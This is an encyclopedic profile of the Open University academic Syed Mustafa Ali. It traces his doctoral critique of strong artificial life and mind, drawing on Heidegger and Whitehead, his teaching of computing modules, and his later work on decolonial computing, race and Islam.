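# Syed Mustafa Ali: from a Heideggerian doctorate on artificial life and mind to decolonial computing at the Open University

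## Who is Syed Mustafa Ali, and what posts has he held?

Syed Mustafa Ali is a British academic and Senior Lecturer in Computing at the Open University, a distance-teaching university in Milton Keynes, England. He has worked there since 2000. His early writing is on the philosophy of artificial life and artificial intelligence (AI). Since about 2011 he has written mainly on race, colonialism and religion in computing, much of it under the heading of "decolonial computing". Some pages call him Mustafa Ali.

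Readers of the AI literature are most likely to encounter him as a critic. His articles include "'White Crisis' and/as 'Existential Risk'" (2019) and "AI and/as Racialised Political Theology" (2024), which, as their titles suggest, discuss current hopes and fears about AI alongside the history of race and religion. The Open University's Knowledge Media Institute (KMi) also lists him as a researcher on Shifting Power, a project on how AI may affect justice. UK Research and Innovation, the national research funder, pays for the project through a fellowship.

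### Degrees and the doctorate

Ali trained as an engineer, according to his Open University staff profile, *Dr (Syed) Mustafa Ali*. He took a Bachelor of Engineering degree in electronics and computer science at University College London in 1990 and a master's degree in digital electronics at Brunel University in 1992. He stayed at Brunel for a doctorate in the Department of Electrical Engineering and Electronics, funded by Britain's Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, and finished in 1999. Robert Zimmer and Mike Elstob supervised him, and Peter Cariani of Harvard University examined the dissertation.

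Ali's doctoral thesis has an odd title for an electrical engineering department. It begins *The Concept of Poiesis* and ends with the words "Heideggerian Critique of Computationally Emergent Artificiality". In the thesis, Ali draws on the philosopher Martin Heidegger to criticise the idea of artificial phenomena that emerge from computation.

A property is emergent if a whole has it but its parts do not. A glass of water is liquid, for example, although no single molecule in it is. Philosophers disagree about whether such properties surprise only an observer who has not worked out what follows from the parts, or are new in the stronger sense that even complete knowledge of the parts would not be enough to deduce them.

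Artificial life is the attempt, mostly by computer simulation, to produce the behaviour of living things, or life itself, from simple interacting parts. A common tool is the cellular automaton, a grid of cells in which each cell changes state at every step according to the states of its neighbours. Ali's profile lists a variety of these among his former research interests. In the best-known example, John Conway's Game of Life, a cell that is on stays on if two or three of its eight neighbours are on, and a cell that is off turns on if exactly three are. Every other cell is off at the next step. Some patterns travel across the grid even though the rules don't include movement, and people in the field call such results emergent. Artificial life also involves robots. Students on the University of Sussex's *Acquired Intelligence & Adaptive Behaviour* module, which groups artificial life with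 "New-wave AI", work on evolutionary algorithms and on both simulated and physical robots.

Martin Heidegger (1889–1976) was a German philosopher who worked in phenomenology, the attempt to describe things as they appear in experience, before any theory explains them. He used it to ask what it is for something to be, starting from people absorbed in practical activity, such as a carpenter who attends to the job and hardly notices the hammer. Later he asked the same sort of question about technology. He used the Greek word *poiesis*, or bringing forth, for any way something comes to be, whether by growth or by making. This includes craft, or *techné*. Bunz (2020), in *Aesthetics of New AI*, quotes him as saying, "Techné belongs to bringing forth, to poiesis." The everyday view of a technology as just an instrument for some purpose leaves out this bringing forth. Lally (2016), in *The Ontology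 of Technology*, traces that view to an ambiguity in what later thinkers inherited from Aristotle.

### From Brunel to the Open University

Ali's first academic post was a lectureship in Brunel's Department of Information Systems and Computing, from 1999 to 2000. He taught undergraduates functional programming, formal systems and computer structures, and postgraduates information systems architecture and the foundations of intelligent systems. He then moved to the Open University as Lecturer in Computing and was promoted to Senior Lecturer in 2026, a rank his profile equates with associate professor. As of late November 2026, the profile listed no later post, and its only other appointments since 2000 were brief visiting posts in Granada and Kerala.

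The Open University's *People* page for his research group still lists him as Lecturer, as does the University of Cambridge's *Dr Syed Mustafa Ali*, a page from a project on the history of AI. Sources also differ on the name of his department. Ali (2003), in *Too Far, Yet Not Far Enough*, a reply to an article on technology by Héctor José Huyke, gave his address as the Computing Department. The introduction to an interview, Ali and KS (2016), in *Towards an Islamic Decoloniality*, places him in the Faculty of Mathematics, Computing and Technology. He now belongs to the School of Computing and Communications, in the Faculty of Science, Technology, Engineering and Mathematics (STEM). His profile lists the whole period as one continuous post.

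The Open University received its Royal Charter on 23 April 1969. It is the largest university in the United Kingdom by student numbers, and most of its courses have no entry requirements. Its *Financial Statements For the year ended 31 July 2025* (2025) give a total of 204,220 students for 2024/25. The university taught 136,999 of them directly, and partner institutions taught most of the others on programmes that the university validates.

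Lecturers at the Open University do little lecturing. Their main teaching task is to write the texts and online activities that students work through at home. *Our Teaching Model*, a page from another Open University school that uses the same system, describes the process. A module, the unit of study, takes 300 or 600 hours. A team of typically three to five academics, with editors and media specialists, spends two to three years producing it. Each academic drafts a topic or two and critiques the others' drafts. The module is then run with students, a stage the university calls "presentation", which typically lasts about eight years. Part-time associate lecturers each tutor a group of about twenty students and mark their assignments, and staff tutors recruit and manage the associate lecturers. Central academics, including Ali, prepare the assessments and marking guides, answer questions on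 the forums and sit on results panels. They spend roughly 60% of their time on teaching and 40% on research.

Each module team has a chair, one for production and later one for presentation. Ali has chaired, or helped to chair, the following:

| Module | Role | Years |
|---|---|---|
| M150 Data, Computing and Information | Presentation chair | 2005–2006 |
| TU100 My Digital Life | Production sub-chair | 2009–2011 |
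| M255 Object-Oriented Programming with Java | Presentation chair | 2011–2013 |
| M250 Object-Oriented Java Programming | Presentation chair | 2013–2020 |
| TMXY227 Change, Strategy and Projects at Work | Presentation chair | Appointed 2024 |
| TMXY476 Apprenticeship Computing & IT Project | Production chair, now presentation chair | Appointed 2024 |

For nine years, while he was publishing on race and colonialism, the modules he chaired were in Java, a general-purpose programming language. According to the Open University's description, students on M250 build increasingly complex programs from scratch, learn to find what they need in a library of ready-made code, and write data to files. The module continued after his time as chair, and the Open University's *Object-oriented Java programming* page advertised a start in October 2026. The university's *Object-oriented programming with Java*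 record gives 2012 as the end of M255, a year before Ali's own dates end, but the record carries a warning against relying on its dates.

The modules he has helped to write reflect his philosophical interests. He contributed material on philosophical issues in AI to M366, Natural and Artificial Intelligence, which the Open University told prospective students not to expect to be a conventional computing module. The first two blocks covered traditional AI, which tries to reproduce human reasoning and planning in a computer. The third used insects and other animals as examples and explained purposeful behaviour through interaction, emergence, adaptation and selection. The next two covered neural networks and evolutionary computation, and in the sixth students formed their own view of AI's significance and future. The module's subject matter was close to that of his doctorate. The Open University's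 *Natural and artificial intelligence* record lists the module as running from October 2007 to October 2014.

For TM353, a module on planning IT systems, he wrote about complexity, power, the digital divide and the legacies of colonialism, so computing students encountered some of his later subject in an ordinary course. His newest work is on TM342, Ethics of AI. He joined its production team by invitation in 2025 and is writing the first block with Ian Kenny. According to the Open University's *BSc (Honours) Computer Science with Artificial Intelligence* page, the module is planned to start for the first time in February 2029 and will be a compulsory 30-credit part of the degree's final stage.

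### The Critical Information Studies group

Ali also convenes the Critical Information Studies (CrIS) group in his school. Its members study algorithms, big data, AI, internet governance and the digital divide. They ask how people describe, design and use these things, and who holds power over whom as a result. "Critical" here mostly refers to this attention to power. The Open University's *Critical Information Studies Group* page lists approaches from phenomenology to feminism and political economy, and interests from information retrieval to the study of religion "through an informational lens". The school's page, the Open University's *Critical information studies* (2026), gives the goal as "to study and change the impact of information on society".

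The group took this direction gradually. A colleague of Ali's wrote in *Race, gender and class* (2018) that the group was "increasingly focused" on building such a discipline, and mentioned many discussions with him about how race and gender interact. The *People* page lists twelve people, few of whom started out in social theory. David Chapman, now retired, designed optical fibre systems for the electronics company Plessey. Magnus Ramage writes on the history of systems thinking, Steve Walker has studied how trade unions use computers, and Zoe Tompkins came from IT project management and later trained as a social worker. One of the two current projects on the Open University's *Activities* page concerns unequal treatment of women's injuries in recreational sport, which suggests that members follow the group's theme only loosely.

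Within the group, Ali works on algorithmic racism and decolonial computing. This work draws on two bodies of thought, which he combines with Heidegger's philosophy.

Critical race theory is scholarship that treats race as a social and political structure and racism as systemic, not only a matter of individual prejudice. American legal scholars developed it in the 1970s and 1980s to explain why racial inequality had survived the civil rights laws. In this view, a computer system can disadvantage people by race even if none of its programmers is prejudiced, because its data, its purposes and the institutions around it have a racial history.

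Decolonial thought is a largely Latin American tradition which holds that colonial hierarchies of power and knowledge outlast colonial rule. Its members call these surviving hierarchies "coloniality", a term from the Peruvian sociologist Aníbal Quijano. In a 2016 interview with Shameer KS, Ali drew on Quijano, Walter Mignolo and Ramón Grosfoguel to argue that this order began in 1492. He distinguished the worldwide racial system that grew from it from both later local forms of racism and older hierarchies such as caste. Decolonial thought makes claims about both knowledge and politics. In their talk *Decolonising Computing*, Tompkins, Feliciello and Singh (2024), all from Ali's school, describe the claim about knowledge as no longer treating the West or the global North as the place where knowledge comes from, and the claim about politics as giving preference to those on the margins.

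Decolonial computing is Ali's proposal to examine and practise computing with attention to its place in those hierarchies. In *Decolonising computing?*, Ali (2021) bases the proposal on the argument that computing "might" still carry traces of colonialism, because computing is a modern phenomenon, and modernity rests on colonialism and has never separated itself from it. The argument depends almost entirely on the premise about modernity and colonialism.

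The group has applied the idea to its own university through the Decolonising Computing project, funded by eSTEeM, the university's centre for scholarship and innovation in STEM teaching. The project aims to work out what computing teachers there should teach, and how, if they take the decolonial criticism seriously. It covers whole programmes, whereas other work on the STEM curriculum had concentrated on first-level modules. According to the Open University's *Decolonising Computing (eSTEeM)* page, which draws on Ali's papers of 2014 and 2016, anyone who adopts the approach should consider their own position when they design or study a system, and think about what it would mean to build systems with and for people at the peripheries of the world economy. Ali, Ramage and five colleagues reported on the work in *Milestones and Challenges in Decolonising Computing* at the centre's annual conference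 in May 2022.

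## What did his doctorate argue about artificial life and mind?

Ali's doctorate argued against a hope, common in artificial life research in the 1990s, that something alive or even conscious will emerge if enough simple parts interact inside a computer. The artist Simon Penny called those with the strongest version of this view "hard" Alifers, who held that self-replicating digital organisms are "alive in every sense". Ali uses the term strong artificiality for the general claim that artefacts can be real instances of natural phenomena, including life and minds, and not only imitations.

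Many researchers made weaker claims. Bedau (1997), in *Weak Emergence*, defended an "innocent" kind of emergence, in which a pattern follows from the rules but nobody can predict it without running the simulation. The moving patterns in the Game of Life are an example, and Ali's argument does not apply to them. He asks whether anything that emerges in a computer could be alive or have experiences.

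Ali offers the thesis for download on his academia.edu page. The argument as reconstructed here comes from the papers he published between 1998 and 2003. The earliest, *The Question Concerning Emergence* (1998), which he wrote with his supervisors Zimmer and Elstob, has a title modelled on Heidegger's essay "The Question Concerning Technology". Ali (2002), in *The nature of the artificial*, gives the fullest version, in a yearbook edited by the Italian theorist Massimo Negrotti. The argument has four steps:

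1. Experience cannot emerge from matter that has none.
2. Things that come to be in different ways differ in what they are.
3. A maker stands over against materials as a subject against objects, and joins them only from outside, while a natural being partly constitutes itself.
4. So no artefact can be a real instance of life or mind.

The 2002 chapter cites the thesis for the principle that a difference in origin makes a difference in being. The thesis title mentions only Heidegger, so some of the reliance on the philosopher A. N. Whitehead may have come later.

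### Experience and matter

People often describe consciousness as an emergent property of the brain, an example that appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties*. The way water molecules attract and slide past each other explains why water is liquid, but nobody has a comparable explanation of the feeling of pain in terms of nerve cells. The philosopher David Chalmers uses the term "hard problem of consciousness" for the question of how first-person experience can arise from something that has no experience. Ali thinks the question has no answer in that form, and that it is a mistake to start from matter without experience.

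He rejects the easy answer that nobody can know what the world is like in itself. He draws on the philosopher John Searle's point that, with consciousness, the appearance is the reality. A straight stick can look bent in water, but a person who seems to themselves to be in pain is in pain. So people have access to at least one part of the world as it is in itself, and any account of nature has to include it.

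Hubert Dreyfus, the American philosopher who did most to bring Heidegger into debates about AI, thought that AI researchers had unknowingly turned rationalist philosophy into a research programme. He came to suspect that Heidegger's insights were "bad news for those working in AI laboratories". But his reading also suggested a more hopeful possibility. If Heidegger had correctly described how people exist in the world, perhaps engineers could build systems modelled on that description, and conscious experience would emerge in them.

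Ali examined this project in *The end of the Dreyfus affair* (2002), first published as a conference paper in 2001. He started from what he called the Schizophrenia Problem. A computer deals with the cognitive side of a task and leaves emotion out, so a person who works with it has to split the two, which Ali described as a kind of psychic self-amputation. Because emotion is at least partly something people feel, building a machine that removed the split would require solving the hard problem of consciousness. Ali argued that Heidegger could not solve it, because Heidegger too conceived of nature as having no experience. In the 2002 chapter, Ali added that Heidegger thereby divides the world into subjects that experience and objects that do not, and cannot explain how one came from the other.

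Ali turned instead to Whitehead (1861–1947), an English mathematician who became a philosopher. Whitehead's view, which the American philosopher David Ray Griffin named panexperientialism, is that the basic units of nature are brief events with some degree of experience. Each event begins by taking in the events before it, which is ordinary physical causation described from the side of the effect. The event itself then determines, within narrow limits, what it will become. Once it has done so, it is over and can only act as a cause on later events.

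In a proton, the second part hardly matters. Each event has repeated the one before it for billions of years, so on this view the laws of nature are very old habits. Something new arises when an event takes up a possibility that an earlier event entertained and passes it on to later events.

On this view, stones and clouds have no feelings of their own, because they are aggregates whose smallest parts experience something but whose whole does not. An animal is a "compound individual", with a higher-level experience that unifies the rest and has more power over the whole than any other member. In Whitehead's phrase, "the many become one, and are increased by one". Ali takes this kind of emergence to be real, and not just a matter of how observers describe things. But he denies that experience could emerge where there was none before.

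### Growing and making

To tell wholes that are individuals from those that are only aggregates, Griffin proposed asking whether a thing's behaviour seems to need a central agent with some spontaneity. Ali objects that behaviour does not reliably show whether a thing has experience. Some people with Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder, are completely paralysed but fully conscious. As an example of behaviour without the experience it suggests, he cites Searle's Chinese Room, a thought experiment in which a man who knows no Chinese produces good answers in Chinese by following rules. Ali therefore looks instead at how a thing came to be.

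He takes his example, a wheel, from the Australian biologist Charles Birch. The wheel is the same whether it is turning or standing still, because its unity is mechanical and comes from an engineer. A spoke would be the same spoke if it lay on a bench, so philosophers call its relation to the wheel external. An internal relation helps to make its members what they are, and Birch thought that natural individuals, "from protons to people", have internal relations with their surroundings.

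The principle behind the example combines Heidegger's view that being and becoming belong together with Whitehead's view that an event's existence is its process of becoming. Ali infers that things that come to be in different ways are different kinds of thing. Growth and making are different modes of poiesis, and he calls the mode that produces artefacts "artificing".

In artificing, the maker stands apart from the material, as a subject facing an object. Ali takes this idea from Heidegger's later work on technology, and insists that this separation is more than a way of looking at things, because it prevents the material from showing what it is by itself. The maker then applies a plan. Any plan is abstract because it selects what matters for a purpose and drops the rest, including the material's surroundings and history. According to Ali, this "freezes" the events in the material. They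 can no longer pass from experiencing subject to finished object in the usual way, and they enter the artefact as pieces arranged in space.

For part of this account, Ali relies on the Belgian philosopher Jean Ladrière, who described making as a break in the continuity of natural growth. Ali explains in a footnote that he swapped "object" and "subject" in the quotation because, in Whitehead's philosophy, the things that act by themselves are subjects. So Ladrière supports the idea of a break, but not the idea that matter has experience to lose.

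Negrotti also doubted that people could replicate nature, but for other reasons. He defined the artificial as something that people build, on the model of something natural, with different materials and procedures. An artificial heart reproduces the pumping but not the muscle. Its designers have to decide which performance is essential, and because observers can study nature at endlessly many levels, the designers always leave something out. Negrotti allowed three exceptions: mass production, the copying of a computer program, and cases in which people combine natural ingredients that suffice to produce the whole system, as in artificial insemination.

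Artificial insemination is also an awkward case for Ali, because people arrange it with instruments and for a purpose, yet the result is an ordinary living thing. He deals with it by dividing a natural being's coming-to-be into two phases. In the preparatory phase, earlier events act on the being from outside, and a technician can contribute by bringing egg and sperm together. In what he calls the consummatory phase, the new being completes itself by accepting some of these influences and excluding others, which nobody can do for it. Artificial insemination is therefore a hybrid, and it succeeds because of what is natural in it. A wheel has no consummatory phase, since the engineer finishes it, and by this reasoning neither does a simulated organism.

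A natural being also goes on making itself after it comes into existence. Ali quotes the philosopher Frederick Ferré, who expected that people would clone human organisms but "human persons, never", because a clone would become a particular person partly through its own self-determination. Genetically modified organisms are another mixed case. The philosopher Keekok Lee suggested that natural selection in the wild would gradually make their descendants natural things again. Ali replies that this could happen only as long as some wild nature remained.

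Ali concludes that strong artificiality is "radically undermined" if nature is as Whitehead described it. Negrotti had reached a similar conclusion from the limits of human knowledge. Ali argues that even complete knowledge would not help, because a maker cannot supply another being's self-causation.

### Do technologies have ends of their own?

In 2003 Ali took up a related question about everyday technology. In *Technologies and the Devaluation of What is Near*, Huyke (2003) argued that technologies have "intrinsic ends" and are agents in history. A television, for instance, changes how a household uses its rooms and how people behave in them. A student from Colombia told Huyke that the internet let her talk to her family every day, and he worried about what happened to the things close at hand while she was talking to them. Because people do not usually design communication technologies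 to devalue what is near, Huyke located that end in the technologies themselves.

Ali broadly supported Huyke's political proposals but thought this was a mistake. An end that no individual intended may still come from people collectively. Money, to use Searle's example, has value because people collectively accept it, and no one person's intention is enough to give it value. Ali suggested that the ends of large technological systems are "emergent-derivative". They arise when many devices interact, each with ends that people have built into it.

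To explain this, he used the theory of non-linear systems, in which the behaviour of interest comes from interactions between the parts and disappears when the parts are studied separately. He quoted Christopher Langton, who founded the field of artificial life, on this point. Ali therefore accepted that artefacts have emergent properties, but held that these reduce to the parts and their interactions, which in turn depend on human intentions. By contrast, the whole in a compound individual, as he had described it a year earlier, is a new subject.

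He also had practical objections. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier had warned that people who treat software as an agent lower their opinion of themselves, and that designers then lose the feedback they need. Ali cited the view that designers are not responsible for harm they could not reasonably predict or control, but he saw no reason to hold the machine responsible instead. He thought it might be wiser to ask, as the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum had urged, whether people should build technologies they cannot understand or control.

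Ali still drew on Heidegger in the rest of the reply, whatever he thought of Heidegger's view of nature. Huyke understood nearness as rooted in a local culture. For Heidegger, something can be a short distance away and still not be near, because nearness depends on how things matter to people who dwell among them. Ali added that technology can also devalue what is far away. A telescope brings the moon closer but cuts it off from the sky around it. He recommended what Heidegger called releasement, an attitude of using technology without being attached to it.

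### How strong is the argument?

Panexperientialism is a minority view in philosophy, and Ali needs it both to avoid the hard problem and to explain what natural things have that artefacts lack. A reader who expects neuroscience to explain consciousness eventually, or who thinks the hard problem rests on a confusion, has little reason to adopt it. It also faces the combination problem, which is to explain how tiny experiences add up to one large one. Whitehead's phrase about the many becoming one describes this combination but doesn't explain it.

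Panexperientialism also makes machines harder to exclude. If everything in nature consists of experiencing events, so does silicon, and Ali has to show that making prevents those events from uniting. His argument seems weakest here. A designer's plan leaves out time and context, but it doesn't follow that the finished object does. The atoms in a steel wheel have a history and surroundings, just as they did in the ore. Ali introduces the point with "it might be argued", and elsewhere in the chapter he says that technology cannot reach the inner side of matter, so it is unclear how technology could freeze anything. He could answer that making leaves the smallest events as they were and only stops them from forming a larger individual. He would then have to explain why no arrangement of parts, however intricate, could let them form one, when the arrangement of egg and sperm does.

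Functionalists reject the principle that a different origin means a different kind of thing. They hold that a state is a pain or a belief because of the role it plays: what causes it, what it causes, and how it relates to other states. On that view, a machine with the right organisation would have a mind, whatever its history. Water also counts against the principle in its general form, since water that a chemist makes by burning hydrogen is the same substance as rain. Ali could call this a hybrid, like insemination, because the chemist only brings natural elements together. But a computer also consists of natural elements that someone has brought together, and the principle alone does not settle which cases are hybrids.

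One can accept the principle and still reject the conclusion, as Lee in effect did. She put artefacts and natural things in different categories of being, because artefacts owe their existence to human purposes, but she thought that artefacts might "amply exhibit" sentience. Ali replies that experience isn't the sort of thing an object exhibits, and that Lee's view brings back the hard problem. This reply works only for someone who already agrees that experience cannot come from matter that lacks it. Ali's argument about minds therefore depends mostly on that premise. His argument about artificial life depends more on the idea of self-constitution, because an organism need not be conscious to count as alive.

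Ali's break with Heidegger has a separate weakness, which he acknowledges in a footnote. His criticism assumes that Dreyfus was right to consider Heidegger's philosophy compatible with a scientific account in which consciousness evolved from something non-conscious. Pauli Pylkkö and Carleton Christensen disputed this reading. If Dreyfus was wrong, Ali may not have needed to leave Heidegger for Whitehead, though his objection to emergence from non-experiencing matter would still apply to anyone who accepts it.

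Ali's conclusion is about what an artefact is, not what it can do, and he had already argued that behaviour is inconclusive evidence of experience. The abilities of AI systems in 2026 therefore neither refute nor confirm his conclusion, although language models have led him to return to some of these questions. Unlike a claim that computers will never perform a certain task, the argument can't be disproved by a machine's performance, but it also gives an observer no way to discover that Ali was wrong.

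Peter Cariani was well suited to examine the thesis because he had worked on the same problem and reached a more hopeful answer. In his dissertation, *On the Design of Devices with Emergent Semantic Functions* (1989), he asked how to design devices that construct their own relationships to the physical world. In *Emergence of new signal-primitives in neural systems* (1997), he distinguished combinatoric from creative emergence. Combinatoric emergence forms new combinations of existing elements, as when new words are made from the same alphabet. Creative emergence produces new kinds of elements, such as a new letter.

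Cariani shared some of Ali's doubts about computation. His later *Strategies for creating new informational primitives in minds and machines* describes a purely formal system as isolated from its surroundings. But he thought designers could open it up, for instance by connecting it to people or by giving it sensors and the means to act on the world. He had also written about a device that the British cybernetician Gordon Pask built in the 1950s, in which metal threads grew through a chemical solution until they responded to sound. Pask set up the solution and the electric current but did not design the threads. On Ali's account, the device would presumably count as an artefact, like the wheel. It also has something in common with artificial insemination, where a technician brings the materials together and leaves them to do the rest.

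## How did he come to write about race and colonialism in computing?

Ali's profile lists no publications between 2004 and 2013. The 2004 item has the same title as his 2001 paper on Dreyfus, so his last new work on artefacts and minds dates from 2003. When he published again in 2013, he wrote about race. He taught throughout the gap, and the AI module M366 began during it.

The profile gives no reason for Ali's change of subject, and he does not explain it in his introductory essay on decolonial computing or in his 2020 and 2023 talks on the topic. He took up race first, at a workshop in 2011, and then colonialism. By 2014 he was also giving courses on Islam and decolonial thought.

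### A workshop on information

Ali's colleagues David Chapman and Magnus Ramage ran the workshop in Milton Keynes in September 2011. They called it "The Difference That Makes a Difference", after a definition of information by Gregory Bateson, a British anthropologist who helped to found cybernetics. By this definition, a one-degree drop in room temperature is information for a thermostat because the thermostat responds to it, but the colour of the walls is not. The journal tripleC published a special issue of papers from the workshop, and its *Introduction* summarises the sessions.

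In *Race*, which went online in December 2012, Ali (2012) set out to connect critical race theory with the philosophy of information, two fields that he thought had not yet been brought together. He interpreted Bateson's concept of information and the Jamaican philosopher Charles W. Mills's concept of race in terms of each other. Mills held that race has no biological basis but is real because societies have organised themselves around it. He argued that the "social contract" of European political theory was in practice an agreement among white people to treat everyone else as "subpersons".

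Ali also applied race theory to the concept of information. Bateson defined information as a difference that makes a difference, which leaves open for whom the difference matters. That is the sort of question a critical race theorist would ask. Human bodies differ in countless ways, and many societies have made a few of those differences matter by using them to decide where people could live and whom they could marry.

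Ali justified the pairing by connecting both concepts to Immanuel Kant. Bateson credited Kant with the idea that a piece of chalk contains endless potential facts, from which an observer selects a few. Mills wrote about Kant's ranking of the races and asked whether Kant's "persons", whom everyone must respect, ever included all human beings. This common source is a good reason to compare the two concepts, but it doesn't show that the concept of information has anything racial in it, since one can accept Bateson's point about the chalk while rejecting everything Kant wrote about race.

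The workshop grew into a series, and Ali kept contributing. He presented *Orientalism and/as information* (2015) at its third conference, in Vienna. *Decolonizing Information Narratives* (2017), presented at a meeting in Gothenburg, applied critical race theory and decolonial thought to popular accounts of "the information society".

### Decolonial computing

Ali introduced the term "decolonial computing" in "Towards a Decolonial Computing", published in 2014 in the proceedings of a computer ethics conference. He was responding to Paul Dourish and Scott Mainwaring, who study how people interact with computers. In 2012 they had argued that ubiquitous computing, which puts computers into everyday objects and places, has a "colonial impulse" to expand. Ali agreed but thought the point applied to computing in general.

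Ali (2016) gave a short version of the case in *A Brief Introduction to Decolonial Computing*, published in XRDS, a student magazine of the Association for Computing Machinery. He started from the sociologist Immanuel Wallerstein's account of a world economy that grew out of European expansion after 1492, with Europe as its core and the colonised lands as its periphery. By the 1930s, colonies and former colonies covered 84.6% of the world's land. Formal colonial rule ended with the independence movements of the 1960s, but in Ali's view coloniality outlasted it. He concluded that computing is "necessarily colonial insofar as it is modern".

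The same reasoning would apply to antibiotics and bicycles. They may be colonial too, but then a reader learns little about computing in particular, and a programmer could accept the conclusion without knowing what to change. Ali had also softened the conclusion by 2021, when he wrote only that computing "might" carry traces of colonialism.

Ali offered more specific evidence in a 2020 talk for Black History Month. He pointed out that Charles Babbage designed his calculating engines in imperial Britain, that Alan Turing broke codes in the Second World War, and that the internet and AI began during the Cold War. This history shows who wanted computers and why, but not that today's machines still serve those purposes. His examples of faulty products are more persuasive, though on a narrower point. One soap dispenser responded to white hands but not black ones. A video-call program misclassified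 a Black man's face as background and removed his head from the picture until he put a pale globe behind him.

Ali had made a theoretical version of this point in 2014. Dourish had drawn on phenomenology to argue that designers should think of users as people with bodies rather than disembodied minds. Ali argued that this theory treats the body as having no race, and that in practice a body without a race tends to be a white one. The soap dispenser is a good example of this, even if one rejects the larger argument about modernity.

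Dourish, Lilly Irani and others had already proposed a "postcolonial computing", so Ali had to explain why another term was necessary. He objected that they did not discuss race or reparations. He also objected to their use of postcolonial theory, which relies on Michel Foucault, Jacques Lacan and Jacques Derrida, all of whom worked in France. Ali called the result "a Eurocentric critique of Eurocentrism".

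The 2016 essay ends with two demands, that practitioners consider their own position and that they build systems with and for people at the periphery. Position means where a person works and who they are, which decolonial writers call geo-politics and body-politics. A designer in California with a health app for rural Kenya, for example, would have to ask how both had shaped the design. When working with people at the periphery, practitioners should use what those people already know and aim to reduce the imbalance of power. Ali gave no example of a system built this way and described the proposal as "somewhat under-theorised".

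In his later article for OpenLearn, the Open University's free learning site, Ali distinguished his approach from that of Irani, Anita Say Chan and others who had met at New York University in 2016. They mostly study computing at the margins, such as Latin American networks that try to avoid having a centre. Ali values this work but thinks it distracts from "taking the war to the core", meaning criticism of mainstream computing where it originates. He describes himself as living in the core but marked as an outsider there, partly because he is Muslim. He is undecided about whether decentralisation is good in itself. His aim is to remove the West from the centre, and a world with several centres might achieve that.

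He is also wary of critics who call the harvesting of personal data a new colonialism. In his view, they turn the history of colonised peoples into a metaphor for the worries of people in rich countries. Ali had come close to doing this himself in 2016, when he called the colonial network of land, resources and enslaved people "a prior 'internet of things'". He would presumably answer that he was describing a historical foundation, not drawing a comparison.

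### Islamic decoloniality

In April 2014 Ali gave three seminars under the title "Towards an Islamic Decoloniality" as a visiting scholar at the Euro-Arab Foundation in Granada. He repeated the course at the Ibn Khaldun Institute of Social Sciences in Kerala on 31 December 2014 and 1 January 2015. Ali describes this work as the subsidiary strand of his research.

In the 2016 interview by Ali and KS, after a keynote in Calicut for the Students Islamic Organization, he argued that decolonial thinkers still depend on secular theories from the political left, so "decoloniality itself might need decolonizing". He proposed to do this from within Islam. Islam has a history that includes colonialism, but Ali believes that as revelation it also stands outside history, and that the Qur'an can therefore supply a vocabulary that colonialism did not shape. He rejects "on metaphysical grounds" the view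 that colonial modernity encompasses everything. A reader who doesn't share his faith may still agree that decolonial thought is too secular, but has less reason to think that Islam offers a remedy.

The interviewer asked about verse 5:82, which some Muslims cite against Jews. Ali replied that one should read any verse in three contexts: the circumstances of its revelation, the present reader's situation, and its place among the other verses. He considered the hostile reading a product of modern conditions, including European antisemitism and the conflict over Palestine, and thought the history of earlier relations between Muslims and Jews was evidence against it.

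Ali then brought religion into his work on computing. In the 2016 essay, he quoted the scholar of religion Vincent Lloyd, who had written that every study of religion would need to be a study of race as well. Ali added the converse, that every study of race must also deal with religion. It follows that a study of computing must deal with religion too, but only if one accepts that computing is bound up with race.

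### Heidegger as a European thinker

Ali kept using Heidegger after he changed subject. The 2016 essay draws on Heidegger's claim that modern people encounter everything, themselves included, as "standing-reserve", a stock of resources to order and use. Heidegger saw cybernetics as the culmination of this outlook, and Ali suggests extending the account to big data.

By then he also had a new complaint about Heidegger, whom he had criticised in 2002 for leaving experience out of nature. In *Heidegger and the Islamicate*, Ali (2019) objects that Heidegger excluded most of the world from philosophy. "Islamicate" is the historian Marshall Hodgson's word for the culture that grew up around Islam, including non-Muslims' contributions to it.

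Much of the chapter is about European and American converts to Islam who admired Heidegger. They belonged to the Murabitun World Movement, a Sufi order founded by the Scottish playwright and actor Ian Dallas. Dallas thought that Islam completed the European philosophical tradition and that Heidegger's reflections on being exactly described God. His successor, Umar Vadillo, was more guarded, writing that Heidegger had "finished Philosophy" but could only point vaguely beyond it, and that Islam had to continue from there.

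Ali credits these writers with seeing limits in Heidegger, but he notes that Dallas dismissed the Islam of the East as decadent, and he argues that the movement used Islam to rescue the West. As he had with postcolonial theory, he objects that Heidegger criticised European philosophy from inside it. Here Ali follows the philosopher Nelson Maldonado-Torres, who argued that Heidegger's analysis of human existence ignores colonised people, whose humanity the colonisers denied. Heidegger's example of a carpenter using a hammer illustrates the problem, because an enslaved carpenter was legally property, like the hammer.

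Heidegger knew that medieval Christian philosophers had learned from Ibn Sina (Avicenna), yet he paid Islamic thought little attention. The philosopher Nader El-Bizri offered innocent explanations, such as that Heidegger saw Ibn Sina as part of classical philosophy. Ali finds this "good-natured" but inadequate. He suggests that Heidegger may have inherited a European habit, going back to the Crusades, of leaving Islam out, though Heidegger's silence is poor evidence for either explanation.

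Ali also proposes that the Andalusian Sufi Ibn 'Arabi (1165–1240) may have influenced Heidegger indirectly, through Thomas Aquinas and the German mystic Meister Eckhart. Scholars have found striking resemblances between Eckhart and Ibn 'Arabi, and Aquinas studied in Naples when interest in Muslim learning was strong there. Ali calls the grounds circumstantial, and they are, because two mystics can arrive at similar ideas independently.

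Ali needs something like this proposal to defend his own position. If relying on Foucault and Derrida makes postcolonial theory Eurocentric, relying on Heidegger should make decolonial computing Eurocentric too. In the 2016 interview he discussed a related problem, the poet Audre Lorde's remark that "the master's tools will never dismantle the master's house", and cited the philosopher Lewis Gordon's reply that the master may have taken the tools from other people. If Heidegger's thought has Islamic sources, Ali can defend his use of it in the same way. But postcolonial theorists could try the same defence by looking for non-European sources of their own.

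Ali does not think Heidegger is enough. Ibn 'Arabi wrote about the *barzakh*, a boundary that touches both sides with the same face and so joins what it separates. Ali thinks this idea could help overcome the division between subject and object, a problem for which he had earlier turned to Whitehead. He also prefers to think of existence as a debt rather than a gift, because a debtor is accountable to someone.

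### Is there anything to decolonise?

Ali led the Open University project described in the first section, "Decolonising Computing: A Resource for Educators", and presented a poster on it in October 2022. As part of the project, Tompkins, Herman and Ramage surveyed undergraduates about decolonising computing for *Perspectives of Distance Learning Students on How to Transform Their Computing Curriculum* (2024).

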